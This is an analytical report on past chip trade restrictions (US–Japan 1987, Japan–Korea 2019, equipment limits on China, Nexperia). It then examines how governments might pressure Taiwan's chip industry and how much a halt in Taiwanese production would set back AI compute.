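No government has cut off a supplier as important to the chip industry as Taiwan, but several have imposed smaller trade restrictions. The United States put tariffs on Japanese goods in 1987 in a dispute over memory chips. Japan restricted chemicals for South Korea's chip factories in 2019, and from 2020 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan limited the machines that Chinese factories could buy. In October 2025 China stopped a Dutch company from exporting chips it finished in China. The damage depended less on the value of the restricted goods than on whether buyers had stocks and could find another supplier in time.

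### The 1987 tariffs on Japan

Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese companies raised their share of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, from under 30% to about 75%. American chipmakers accused them of dumping (selling at unfairly low prices). In September 1986, Japan signed an agreement to end the practice and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A secret letter mentioned a target for foreign companies of slightly above 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

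The Reagan administration soon decided that Japan was not keeping its side of the agreement. On 17 April 1987 it imposed tariffs of 100% on Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools, imports it valued at $300 million a year. It said the tariffs on $135 million of those imports were a response to continued dumping in other countries, and those on the other $165 million to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market.

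The tariffs did not cover chips. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), American officials chose goods made by the big Japanese chip companies, such as NEC and Toshiba, that American consumers could easily replace with other brands. Laptops were the only goods on the list that consumers could not easily replace.

The tariffs did little direct damage. A few weeks later, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Inventory Eases Sting of Penalty Tariffs* reported that they applied to about a third of 1% of Japan's exports to the United States. Many companies had stocks or factories in America, but some with neither lost up to a quarter of their American sales. Toshiba began assembling laptops in California. The administration had included $51 million of 20-inch televisions, based on the previous year's imports, but the strong yen had almost ended that trade. Only 111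 of the sets entered the country in March 1987, before the tariffs began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Color TVs at Issue*.

Even so, the tariffs seem to have achieved one of their aims. Japan's trade ministry had been telling chip companies to cut production so that export prices would rise, and Irwin credits the tariffs with convincing the companies to obey. The United States lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June 1987 and another $84 million in November, when it found that the dumping had stopped.

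The evidence on market access is weaker. The other $165 million of sanctions stayed until 1991, when foreign companies had only 13.4% of Japan's chip market, up from 8.6% in late 1986. Their share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992, more than a year after the tariffs ended. Irwin's shorter account, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, attributes this rise mainly to pressure from the Japanese ministry and to American companies' greater presence in Japan.

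The success against dumping raised costs for American computer makers. The price of a standard memory chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, partly because of the production cuts and partly because demand was booming. Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. Most of that loss came from the 1986 agreement, which the tariffs helped to enforce.

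High memory prices also helped new competitors. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020) describes how South Korean and Taiwanese companies took advantage of the restrictions on Japan's exports. By 2019, chips made up almost a third of Taiwan's goods exports.

### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan's government insisted that a 1965 treaty had already settled such claims. On 1 July 2019, it announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. It said it was worried that Korean companies might resell the chemicals for military use, but most observers saw the controls as retaliation for the court ruling.

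The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic used mainly in displays. Japan's photoresist controls covered only the type used with EUV machines.

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell immediately, to 479 tonnes in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June, according to The Japan Times (2019). To estimate how much of the fall the controls caused, Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of each restricted chemical to South Korea with its exports of the same chemical to other countries, and with its exports of related products. They estimated that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, and that exports were still far below normal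 in 2021.

Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times for products and countries that Japan had not restricted, to see how easily chance could produce such a result. The fall in hydrogen fluoride was well outside the normal range. They found no clear fall in the other two chemicals, but a fall in photoresist would have been very hard to detect in their trade data because the controlled type made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight.

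*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) used more detailed Korean customs records. In this table, an import value of 100 equals the monthly average for the 18 months before the controls.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports before July 2019 | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Monthly average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photoresist | 94% | 192 | 110 |
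| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 109 | 83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | 17 | 12 |

Korean companies almost doubled their purchases of Japanese photoresist in the month Japan announced its export restrictions, then bought much less while they used up the extra stock. They switched to other suppliers for hydrogen fluoride. Kim explains the difference with a model in which the risk that Japan will refuse a licence makes a company want to stockpile, while the extra paperwork makes it want to buy elsewhere. If nearly all of a chemical comes from Japan, the company has few other places to buy it, so it stockpiles.

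The model matches the import figures well, even when Kim assumes that all three chemicals involved equally burdensome paperwork and were equally easy to replace. This suggests Japan's initial market share mattered most. But Kim had to guess how likely Korean companies thought a refusal was. He based his guess on the number of news articles about the dispute and adjusted it to fit what happened, which gave a peak of about 45% in early August 2019. The model is a plausible explanation, but it covers only three chemicals in one dispute and still needs testing on other cases.

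The two studies disagree about whether South Korea found a new source of photoresist. Its imports from Belgium rose to about ten times their expected value, which Makioka and Zhang call a successful substitution. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, and Kim found that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung bought six to ten months' supply this way. Kim's interpretation is more convincing, because a Japanese company still controlled the supply whichever country the shipments came from.

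South Korea reduced its dependence on Japanese hydrogen fluoride by buying more from Taiwan and the United States, and its own companies increased production. Soulbrain, for example, doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid form, according to ETNews.

The controls don't seem to have reduced Korean chip production much. Chip exports dipped in late 2019, but Makioka and Zhang warn that demand for memory was weak everywhere that year. They also found that South Korea's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines almost stopped for a quarter, and suggest that companies delayed purchases because they weren't sure they could get the chemicals. The memory slump could also explain the drop in machine imports, and imports of such expensive machines vary greatly from quarter to quarter.

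The effects were mild mainly because Japan never turned its controls into a ban. Kim says Japan did not enforce any real restriction on the three chemicals. The case is therefore much better evidence of how companies act when they fear losing a supplier than of what happens when they lose one.

Japan's chemical industry as a whole also suffered little. In an earlier version of their study, Makioka and Zhang found that Japan sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States instead, so production did not fall. Japanese suppliers still lost much of their Korean business for years. Korean shoppers also boycotted Japanese goods in retaliation.

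Japan relaxed the photoresist control in December 2019. It lifted all three controls by June 2023, after the two countries' leaders met that March and agreed to restore normal trade. Shortly before the meeting, South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims, which was close to what Japan wanted. The controls probably had little to do with this announcement, which came almost four years after they began, from a new Korean president who wanted better relations with Japan anyway.

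### Limits on machines for Chinese factories

The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, citing its ties to the Chinese military. American suppliers could expect to be refused a licence to sell SMIC equipment needed only for chips at 10 nanometres or below. BIS judged applications for other equipment case by case. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling SMIC an EUV machine.

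In October 2022 BIS extended the limits from one company to all of China. American companies needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or memory chips above certain thresholds. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its own controls in July 2023, and that September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion lithography machines, the most advanced short of EUV. BIS tightened the limits again in December 2024, and all three countries still have controls in force.

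China used the gaps between these steps to stock up on chipmaking machines. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. According to SEMI, the equipment industry's association, spending on chipmaking machines in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, more than in any other country. Stockpiled machines also last much longer than stockpiled chemicals, because a lithography machine can work for decades if its owner can get spare parts.

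SMIC's total capacity kept growing despite the controls. Its reported monthly capacity rose 82%, from the equivalent of about 521,000 eight-inch wafers at the end of 2020 to 948,000 at the end of 2024. Most of this was for older types of chip, which the United States had largely chosen not to restrict.

The controls did much more to limit SMIC's advanced production, although they didn't stop it. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips in 2022. It has since improved the process and expanded production, but it has fallen further behind TSMC, which began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in 2025. SMIC probably couldn't have kept up without EUV. But nobody knows exactly how much of the gap the controls caused, because there is no identical company with access to every machine to compare it with.

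It probably mattered that Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting chipmaking machines. A control by one country can easily fail, as Bown shows with Huawei's switch to Taiwanese and South Korean chip suppliers in 2019. Chinese factories could similarly turn to Japanese and Dutch machines for most of a year after the American rules of October 2022, until Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own. But no company outside the Netherlands could offer them an EUV machine.

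China's stockpiling delayed the harm to the countries that imposed the limits. In the longer term, their equipment makers face more competition from Chinese firms. Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, increased its revenue from about 6 billion yuan in 2020 to about 30 billion in 2024. The controls contributed to that growth, as did Chinese government support and the boom in factory construction.

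### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips, such as the transistors and diodes that control small currents in cars. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might be blacklisted too unless its Chinese ownership changed, according to Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

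On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a rarely invoked emergency law to take power over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious concerns" about the actions of the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang.

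China responded on 4 October by halting exports of Nexperia's finished products. It could do this because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them to China for packaging. The factory in Dongguan had handled about 70% of the company's shipments.

Estimates of Nexperia's importance vary widely. DW repeats a German newspaper's claim that Nexperia supplies 49% of the electronic components in the European car industry. A news report carried by LexisNexis puts Nexperia's share of the market for simple car chips at about 5% by revenue, though much higher by number of chips. Both figures could be roughly right if the 49% counts individual parts, since a car contains hundreds of these chips and they typically cost a few cents each.

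Carmakers had enough chips for only a few weeks, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Nexperia U-Turn*. Other companies made similar parts, but carmakers have to test a new part before they can safely use it, and no competitor could quickly replace Nexperia's volume. Honda stopped production at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. SemiMedia reported that Honda expected the shortage to reduce its operating profit for the year by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) and its North American sales by 110,000 vehicles. A Honda executive blamed the company's reliance on a single supplier for some parts (World Auto Forum, *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*).

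China let exports resume in early November, as part of its truce with Washington. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill. The export halt of about five weeks had helped make the Dutch back down, although the wider truce was at least as important.

But China did not get Nexperia back for Wingtech. The court's measures did not depend on the minister's order, and in February 2026 the court kept them in place and ordered an investigation (CMS, *Europe's chip crisis*, 2026). In November 2026 the court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

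Nexperia has in practice split in two. The Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers to the Dongguan plant in October 2025, accusing the Chinese side of refusing to pay for them. The Chinese side began looking for other wafers within months and has gradually resumed work there, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain. Wingtech denies the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

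### How much carries over to Taiwan

| | Stocks | Substitutes | Time to adapt | Harm to the imposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs on Japan | Weeks or months of computers already in America | Many, including Japanese brands' American factories | Three weeks' notice, but few companies needed more | Dearer memory for computer makers, mostly from the 1986 agreement |
| Japan's controls on South Korea | Six to ten months of photoresist at Samsung | Several for hydrogen fluoride, few for EUV photoresist | Almost four years, with licences available | Lost Korean customers, but little effect on total output |
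| Equipment limits on China | Several years of heavy machine purchases | Chinese machines for some steps, none for EUV | Years, because the limits came in stages | Lost future sales and stronger Chinese competitors |
| China's halt on Nexperia exports | A few weeks | Similar chips, after testing | None before the halt, which lasted about five weeks | A divided company and a weaker Wingtech |

The American tariffs on Japan in 1987 were the only measure here that a friendly government imposed on a leading chip-producing state to change its chip policy. They are a poor guide to the effects of embargoing Taiwan's chips, because American officials deliberately left chips out of the tariffs. They do suggest that a government could put pressure on Taiwan by taxing its other exports. That would be harder than it was with Japan, because much of what Taiwan now sells to the United States is servers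 and other hardware that American data centres need.

The Korean case is a closer comparison for the chips themselves. Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced chips that AI requires, and Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's photoresist imports. Kim's model implies that buyers who feared a cut-off would stockpile, because they could not buy elsewhere. But Samsung could double its purchases in a month because its suppliers had photoresist to sell. TSMC's advanced production lines are already full, so one customer can build up a stock only if another gets fewer chips.

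A factory that runs out of a chemical such as photoresist has to stop, while a data centre that can't buy new AI chips can keep using its old ones for years. But a company that stores new chips for an emergency loses the use of them while better ones come onto the market.

The limits on SMIC are the most relevant precedent for what might happen if Beijing controlled Taiwan's factories. They show that a chipmaker can keep producing, and even improve, with machines it already owns. But SMIC had years to prepare and could still legally buy many foreign machines and parts. TSMC's factories have far better equipment, including the EUV machines that SMIC lacks, but depend more on foreign suppliers to keep it running.

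The Nexperia case is the best guide to how quickly a sudden halt in chip supplies causes harm. Carmakers were in trouble within weeks, even though other companies made similar chips. Nvidia could not replace lost supplies from TSMC by testing a competitor's part, because its designs are tied to TSMC's process and no other foundry could match TSMC's volume. But Honda's losses can't be scaled up to estimate the cost of losing Taiwan, because one missing transistor can keep a finished car from leaving the factory, while a shortage of AI processors mostly slows the construction of new data centres. The comparison works better for the many phones, cars and machines that can't be sold without a particular Taiwanese chip.

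## What could a government gain by sanctioning Taiwan as it is today?

The United States could badly damage Taiwan's chip industry, but it is also the industry's most important customer. A government that sanctioned Taiwan under its current elected leaders would risk its own supply of chips, so it would need a goal worth that risk.

A government might sanction Taiwan to make it enforce export controls on China more strictly, to get chip companies to move production to the United States, or to reduce the number of AI chips in the world. Washington already pursues the first two goals through trade talks and tariffs. Researchers who fear a catastrophe have proposed limiting AI chips worldwide, but no government has adopted the idea. The 2026 trade terms with Taiwan, the MATCH Act (a bill in Congress about chipmaking machines) and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose all put pressure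 on foreign governments or companies, but none of them calls for sanctions on Taiwan itself.

### What each side could withhold

Washington could cut TSMC off from American equipment and software or from its American customers, but either step would leave Nvidia and Apple with very little to sell. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons.

A threat to withhold weapons faces a legal obstacle. Congress wrote arms sales to Taiwan into the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that this kept the sales out of later bargaining with Beijing. A president could still delay deliveries, but that would mainly help China.

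Taiwan has leverage because its customers can't quickly replace it. Its government also limits which technology can leave the island. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's overseas plants can use only processes at least two generations older than its newest one in Taiwan.

A simple model helps to show which threats might work. Taiwan should give in to a threat if:

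cost of complying < probability of the sanction × harm from the sanction

Suppose a concession would cost Taiwan $10 billion. Threatening a tariff that would cost it $20 billion should succeed if Taiwan thinks the tariff is more than 50% likely. Threatening an embargo that would cost it $200 billion should succeed if Taiwan thinks the embargo is more than 5% likely. In principle, even an unlikely embargo could be a powerful threat. But Taiwanese officials know how much American companies depend on TSMC, so they could reasonably put the chance of an embargo far below 5%.

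The judgements in this table follow from who would bear the cost of each measure.

| American threat | Cost to the United States | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to buy Taiwan's chips | Immediate loss of most new AI processors and many other chips | Very low |
| Withhold machines, parts and software from TSMC | Loss of the same chips, but more gradually | Low |
| Withhold weapons | A weaker position against China | Low |
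| Tax chips from companies that don't invest in America | Higher prices, which officials can limit with exemptions | High |
| Fine TSMC, or restrict its sales to China | Very little | High |

### Making Taiwan enforce controls on China

Taiwan has tightened its controls considerably without being sanctioned. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of organisations that need a permit to receive controlled goods from Taiwanese companies. American rules had already cut Huawei off from TSMC, so the listing probably mattered more to Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment. China's foreign ministry said Taiwan's ruling party would ruin the island's interests by complying with American demands, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026).

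A list of companies does little to stop smugglers, who can sell to a buyer that isn't on it. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation has not been a crime under Taiwanese law, so prosecutors have had to charge suspected smugglers with other offences, such as forging documents. Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers on that basis in May 2026.

The following month, Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026) reported that the government was considering much stricter controls. These would cover sales to every customer in China and let prosecutors charge people with smuggling itself. Taiwan had agreed in principle to follow the American approach, probably with thresholds for processing power, but had not decided how closely to copy the US rules.

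By October Taiwan had a firmer plan to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both. The fine alone would not deter many people, because it is about a quarter of the price of one of the AI servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia.

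The new controls were still a plan in early November, when *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the economy ministry intended to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule. That would make enforcement much easier, because Taiwanese police can search a Taiwanese trader's warehouse, in addition to the fines and blacklisting that BIS can impose from Washington.

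The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would match some American controls because it had made "quite some commitments" in its trade agreement with the United States. The agreement also cut American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The United States therefore seems to have obtained the new controls as part of a bargain, though it negotiated while threatening higher tariffs.

Taiwan has reason to want something in return, because the controls could provoke China. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* reports that a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accused the ruling party of recklessly pushing for economic decoupling. China could also retaliate by withholding materials such as germanium. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

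Washington would gain little more by sanctioning Taiwan. Much of the smuggling runs through other countries, including the United States. American investigators also need Taiwanese police and customs records to trace smuggled servers, and Taiwan would have less reason to help a government that was punishing it.

Washington can instead put pressure on individual companies. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, China, that makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips using American equipment. Until the end of 2025, TSMC could import that equipment under a standing permission. BIS then replaced the permission with an annual licence for 2026. If BIS refused to renew the licence, American toolmakers would lose some sales, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan could carry on as before. Samsung and SK Hynix also need annual approval for their Chinese memory factories, which matter much more to them than Nanjing does to TSMC.

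### The MATCH Act

Congress may soon put similar pressure on the allies that make chipmaking machines. American toolmakers cannot legally service machines in Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. According to ChinaTalk, such work brings in as much as 25% of a company's income.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Congress in April, would close this gap in stages. American officials would have 60 days to list the machines that China can't match and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would also have to start negotiating with allied governments at once to restrict sales and servicing. After 150 days they would have to tell Congress which allies had not adopted equivalent controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was making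 verifiable progress.

The United States would then apply its own controls to exports from the remaining allies. It would claim authority over foreign machines with any controlled American content. It could lift the controls once an ally introduced its own. The bill exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, such as TSMC's in Nanjing, and it would expire after five years.

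The bill is not aimed at Taiwan. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as its primary targets. The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as one that makes chipmaking equipment or components, and Taiwan might meet that definition because its companies make parts for foreign toolmakers. Even then, the bill would restrict what those companies could send to certain Chinese facilities, but it would not restrict TSMC's sales to the rest of the world.

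The MATCH Act had not become law by 9 December 2026, but it was close to a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill the day before. Stan (2026) reported in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that both the House and Senate drafts included the MATCH Act. The drafts kept the 150-day deadline, the exemption for foreign-owned factories and the five-year limit. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a slate of chip bills a few days earlier, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

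The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies. A third measure, the Chip Security Act, would give the department a year to start requiring evidence, such as audits or location checks, that chips sold abroad had not ended up with smugglers.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the MATCH Act, which he had told his parliament went "way too far". ASML warned Dutch MPs that the act could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

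ChinaTalk questions whether the United States would seize allied companies' assets or cut them off from American technology. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

The MATCH Act is more credible than Reagan's order because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American authority over their chip machines. It would also restrict ASML's business with China without interrupting the supply of machines to Intel or TSMC. A law would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away in negotiations with Beijing, although officials could still enforce it weakly.

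The bill's effect on China is less certain. Some experts think the foreign machines in Chinese factories would stop working within a year without servicing. But ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could do the same work for someone else. China also makes good etching and deposition machines. The bill could still do serious damage in lithography, because Chinese companies have no comparable replacement for ASML's machines.

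The United States can credibly threaten TSMC's business in China for much the same reason it can credibly threaten ASML's. In both cases it would be restricting sales to a rival and could keep buying what it needs.

### Moving production to the United States

Washington has mainly used tariffs to bring chip factories to America. In January 2026 President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and left open a much broader one. He exempted chips for American data centres. Without that exemption, the tariff could have added as much as $9,000 to the cost of a $36,000 processor, and American AI companies would probably have paid much of it.

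In the same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to support them. In return, the United States offered Taiwanese chipmakers relief from its chip tariffs if they built factories in America. According to the Commerce Department's summary of the deal, a company may import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity free of these tariffs while it builds a factory, and 1.5 times the new capacity after the factory is finished.

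A company gets a duty-free allowance only if it builds in America. A company building a factory for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction, but only 30,000 once the factory was complete. This reduction gives the company a reason to start another factory.

TSMC has its own plan to invest $165 billion in the United States, including six chip factories in Arizona, one of which was operating by spring 2026. The tariffs probably made the plan bigger, but they can't explain all of it, because TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and its American customers want more capacity wherever they can get it. The commitments are also easier to announce than to carry out, since a modern chip factory takes years to build.

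The Taiwanese government has refused to go as far as Washington wants. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that it would be "impossible" to move 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States. The American goal of meeting 40% of US demand at home is smaller, because Taiwan also makes many chips for customers elsewhere, but it would still be very hard to reach by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan's chip industry has more than 300 companies, many of them close together, and TSMC relies on specialised suppliers and workers that Arizona largely lacks.

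An embargo would probably slow the move of chip production to the United States. TSMC pays for its Arizona factories largely with money from chips it makes in Taiwan, and it needs experienced Taiwanese engineers to get them running. If the United States stopped buying the chips, TSMC would have less money to build with, and American companies would have nowhere else to get most of their processors in the meantime.

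Relocation also makes future threats more credible, because each new factory in Arizona would make it easier for the United States to do without Taiwan's output. Agreeing to relocation would therefore weaken Taiwan's position in the next negotiation, which gives Taiwan a reason to resist it that doesn't apply to export controls on China. Washington could promise never to take advantage of this, but a later president could break the promise.

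The N-2 rule protects Taiwan from some of that risk. At the start of 2026, TSMC's newest process in mass production was 2 nanometres. Its 3-nanometre process is one generation older, and its 5-nanometre family, which includes the 4-nanometre process it uses in Arizona, is two generations older. Under a strict reading, TSMC could not make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona until it was running a newer generation than 2 nanometres in Taiwan. How much the rule restricts TSMC depends on what officials count as a generation, because the company also sells improved versions of each process.

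Taiwan loses little by enforcing this limit, since foreign customers can still buy the newest chips from its factories at home. It has also been willing to prosecute people who allegedly passed TSMC's secrets to companies in friendly countries. In April 2026, a court sentenced a Tokyo Electron engineer to ten years in prison for industrial espionage against TSMC, according to IntelliNews. Prosecutors have also investigated a former TSMC manager suspected of taking secrets to Intel.

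### Limiting the world's supply of AI chips

An embargo threat would be more believable from a government that wanted fewer AI chips to exist. The embargo would still harm its economy, but the government would regard the loss of AI chips as a benefit.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would create a coalition of such governments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They want the United States and China to lead a halt to work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades.

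The treaty would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits work only if the coalition knows where the chips are. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their full 16-bit speed need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. A secret data centre with 10,000 H100s could do it in about three days. The coalition would therefore search for existing chips and track new ones from production onwards, so that nobody could smuggle them out of the monitoring system.

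The treaty's main components don't include a cap on chip production. A chip-producing state could keep making AI processors if it let the coalition track them and sold them only for monitored use. A cap would make it harder to build a large secret data centre, but it would also reduce the supply of chips for uses the authors consider safe, such as running existing models.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join if the United States and China do. They suggest offering reluctant states benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. If those failed, the coalition could impose sanctions and export controls and, if necessary, disrupt attempts to develop superintelligence.

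If Taiwan refused to let the coalition track its chips, the coalition, with the Netherlands and Japan as members, could withhold the machines, parts and chemicals that TSMC needs. The threat would be believable because the leading buyers would already have agreed to restrict AI chips.

But sanctions on Taiwan would be an indirect way to reduce the supply of chips. Washington could instead tell Nvidia, Google and AMD to order fewer. The coalition would need to pressure Taiwan only if TSMC started making unmonitored chips for a customer outside the coalition's control.

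Even then, a general embargo would be a poor choice, because it would mostly stop processors for phones, laptops and other products. The coalition could instead stop most AI chips by withholding high-bandwidth memory, which few phones or laptops use.

China would help lead the coalition but doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might object to letting Taiwan sign the treaty or join its governing council. The coalition's offer of security would also mean little to Taiwan, because China is the country most likely to attack it. Taiwan would probably want a separate American guarantee, which China would resist.

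If the two powers settled that dispute, Taiwan would have strong reasons to cooperate, because it could hardly sell many AI chips against the wishes of both its most important customer and its most powerful neighbour. Sanctions would then be a credible threat that the coalition might never need to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and current American policy is to build as much AI computing capacity at home as possible.

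### How Taipei sees its position

Taiwan's government presents itself as a partner in American chip policy. In January 2026 it issued a joint statement with Washington supporting Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, although Taiwan had not become a full signatory by April. It also agrees with Washington that AI chips should not reach China illegally.

Taiwan is much warier of measures that could harm its own industry. It exported $78.5 billion of goods in May 2026, 52% more than a year earlier, largely because of demand for AI hardware. Its stock market has become the fifth largest in the world, and its leaders have said they are uncomfortable restricting the companies behind that growth. Many Taiwanese people also believe their chip industry gives the United States a reason to protect them. The Stimson Center says Washington will need to rebuild the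 trust it lost by pushing to move production out of Taiwan.

Taiwan has shown little willingness to use chips as a weapon. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its diplomatic office there, then reversed the decision 48 hours later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would respond if others harmed its interests. Since Taiwan dropped a restriction on a minor customer so quickly, a threat to cut off the United States would be hard to believe.

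## How far would a halt in Taiwanese production set back AI compute?

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped production, AI companies would still have the processors already running in their data centres but would lose the ones they expected to install next. These companies have recently more than doubled their compute each year, so a one-year halt could leave the world with less than half the AI compute it would otherwise have had.

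### The stock and the flow

A simple estimate of the setback requires the installed stock of AI chips and its growth rate. The Taipei Times, reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts the stock at the equivalent of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, companies would add the equivalent of 39.3 million H100s over another year, bringing the stock to 56.4 million.

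If a production halt eliminated 90% of those additions, roughly Taiwan's share of high-end chip output, companies would add only 3.9 million and end the year with 21.0 million, or 37% of the expected stock. Normal growth would have taken them to 21.0 million in about two months, so they would finish the year about ten months behind.

The loss would be smaller if it matched Taiwan's 62% share of advanced logic capacity. Companies would then add 14.9 million, finish with 57% of the expected stock and lose a little under six months of growth. The general formula is:

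share of expected stock = (1 + (1 − loss) × (growth − 1)) ÷ growth

The formula does not include the size of the starting stock, so these percentages are the same whether the world began with 17.1 million H100 equivalents or the 20 million that Epoch AI now estimates for the end of 2025. The growth rate matters much more, and 3.3 is probably too high for a halt that began now.

That rate comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. It measures growth in the total capacity of the AI chips that the main designers had sold, though the newspaper describes it as growth in the computing power of AI models. The data begin in 2022, but some of the first quarters are incomplete and Google's chips don't appear until the end of that year, which lowers the starting count and makes later growth look faster.

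The average also includes 2023, when growth was exceptional after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year in 2023, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A November 2026 update in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

The lower figure fits Epoch AI's other estimates. Epoch calculated that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so that year's additions were twice the stock at the start of the year. If additions in 2026 were 2.5 times as large as in 2025, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.7.

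| Share of a year's additions lost | Stock as a share of what was expected, at 3.3-fold growth | Stock as a share of what was expected, at 2.6-fold growth | Growth lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 62% | 57% | 62% | About 6 months |
| 90% | 37% | 45% | About 10 months |
| 100% | 30% | 38% | 12 months |

Slower growth makes the shortfall smaller, but it hardly changes the number of months lost.

### What the calculation assumes

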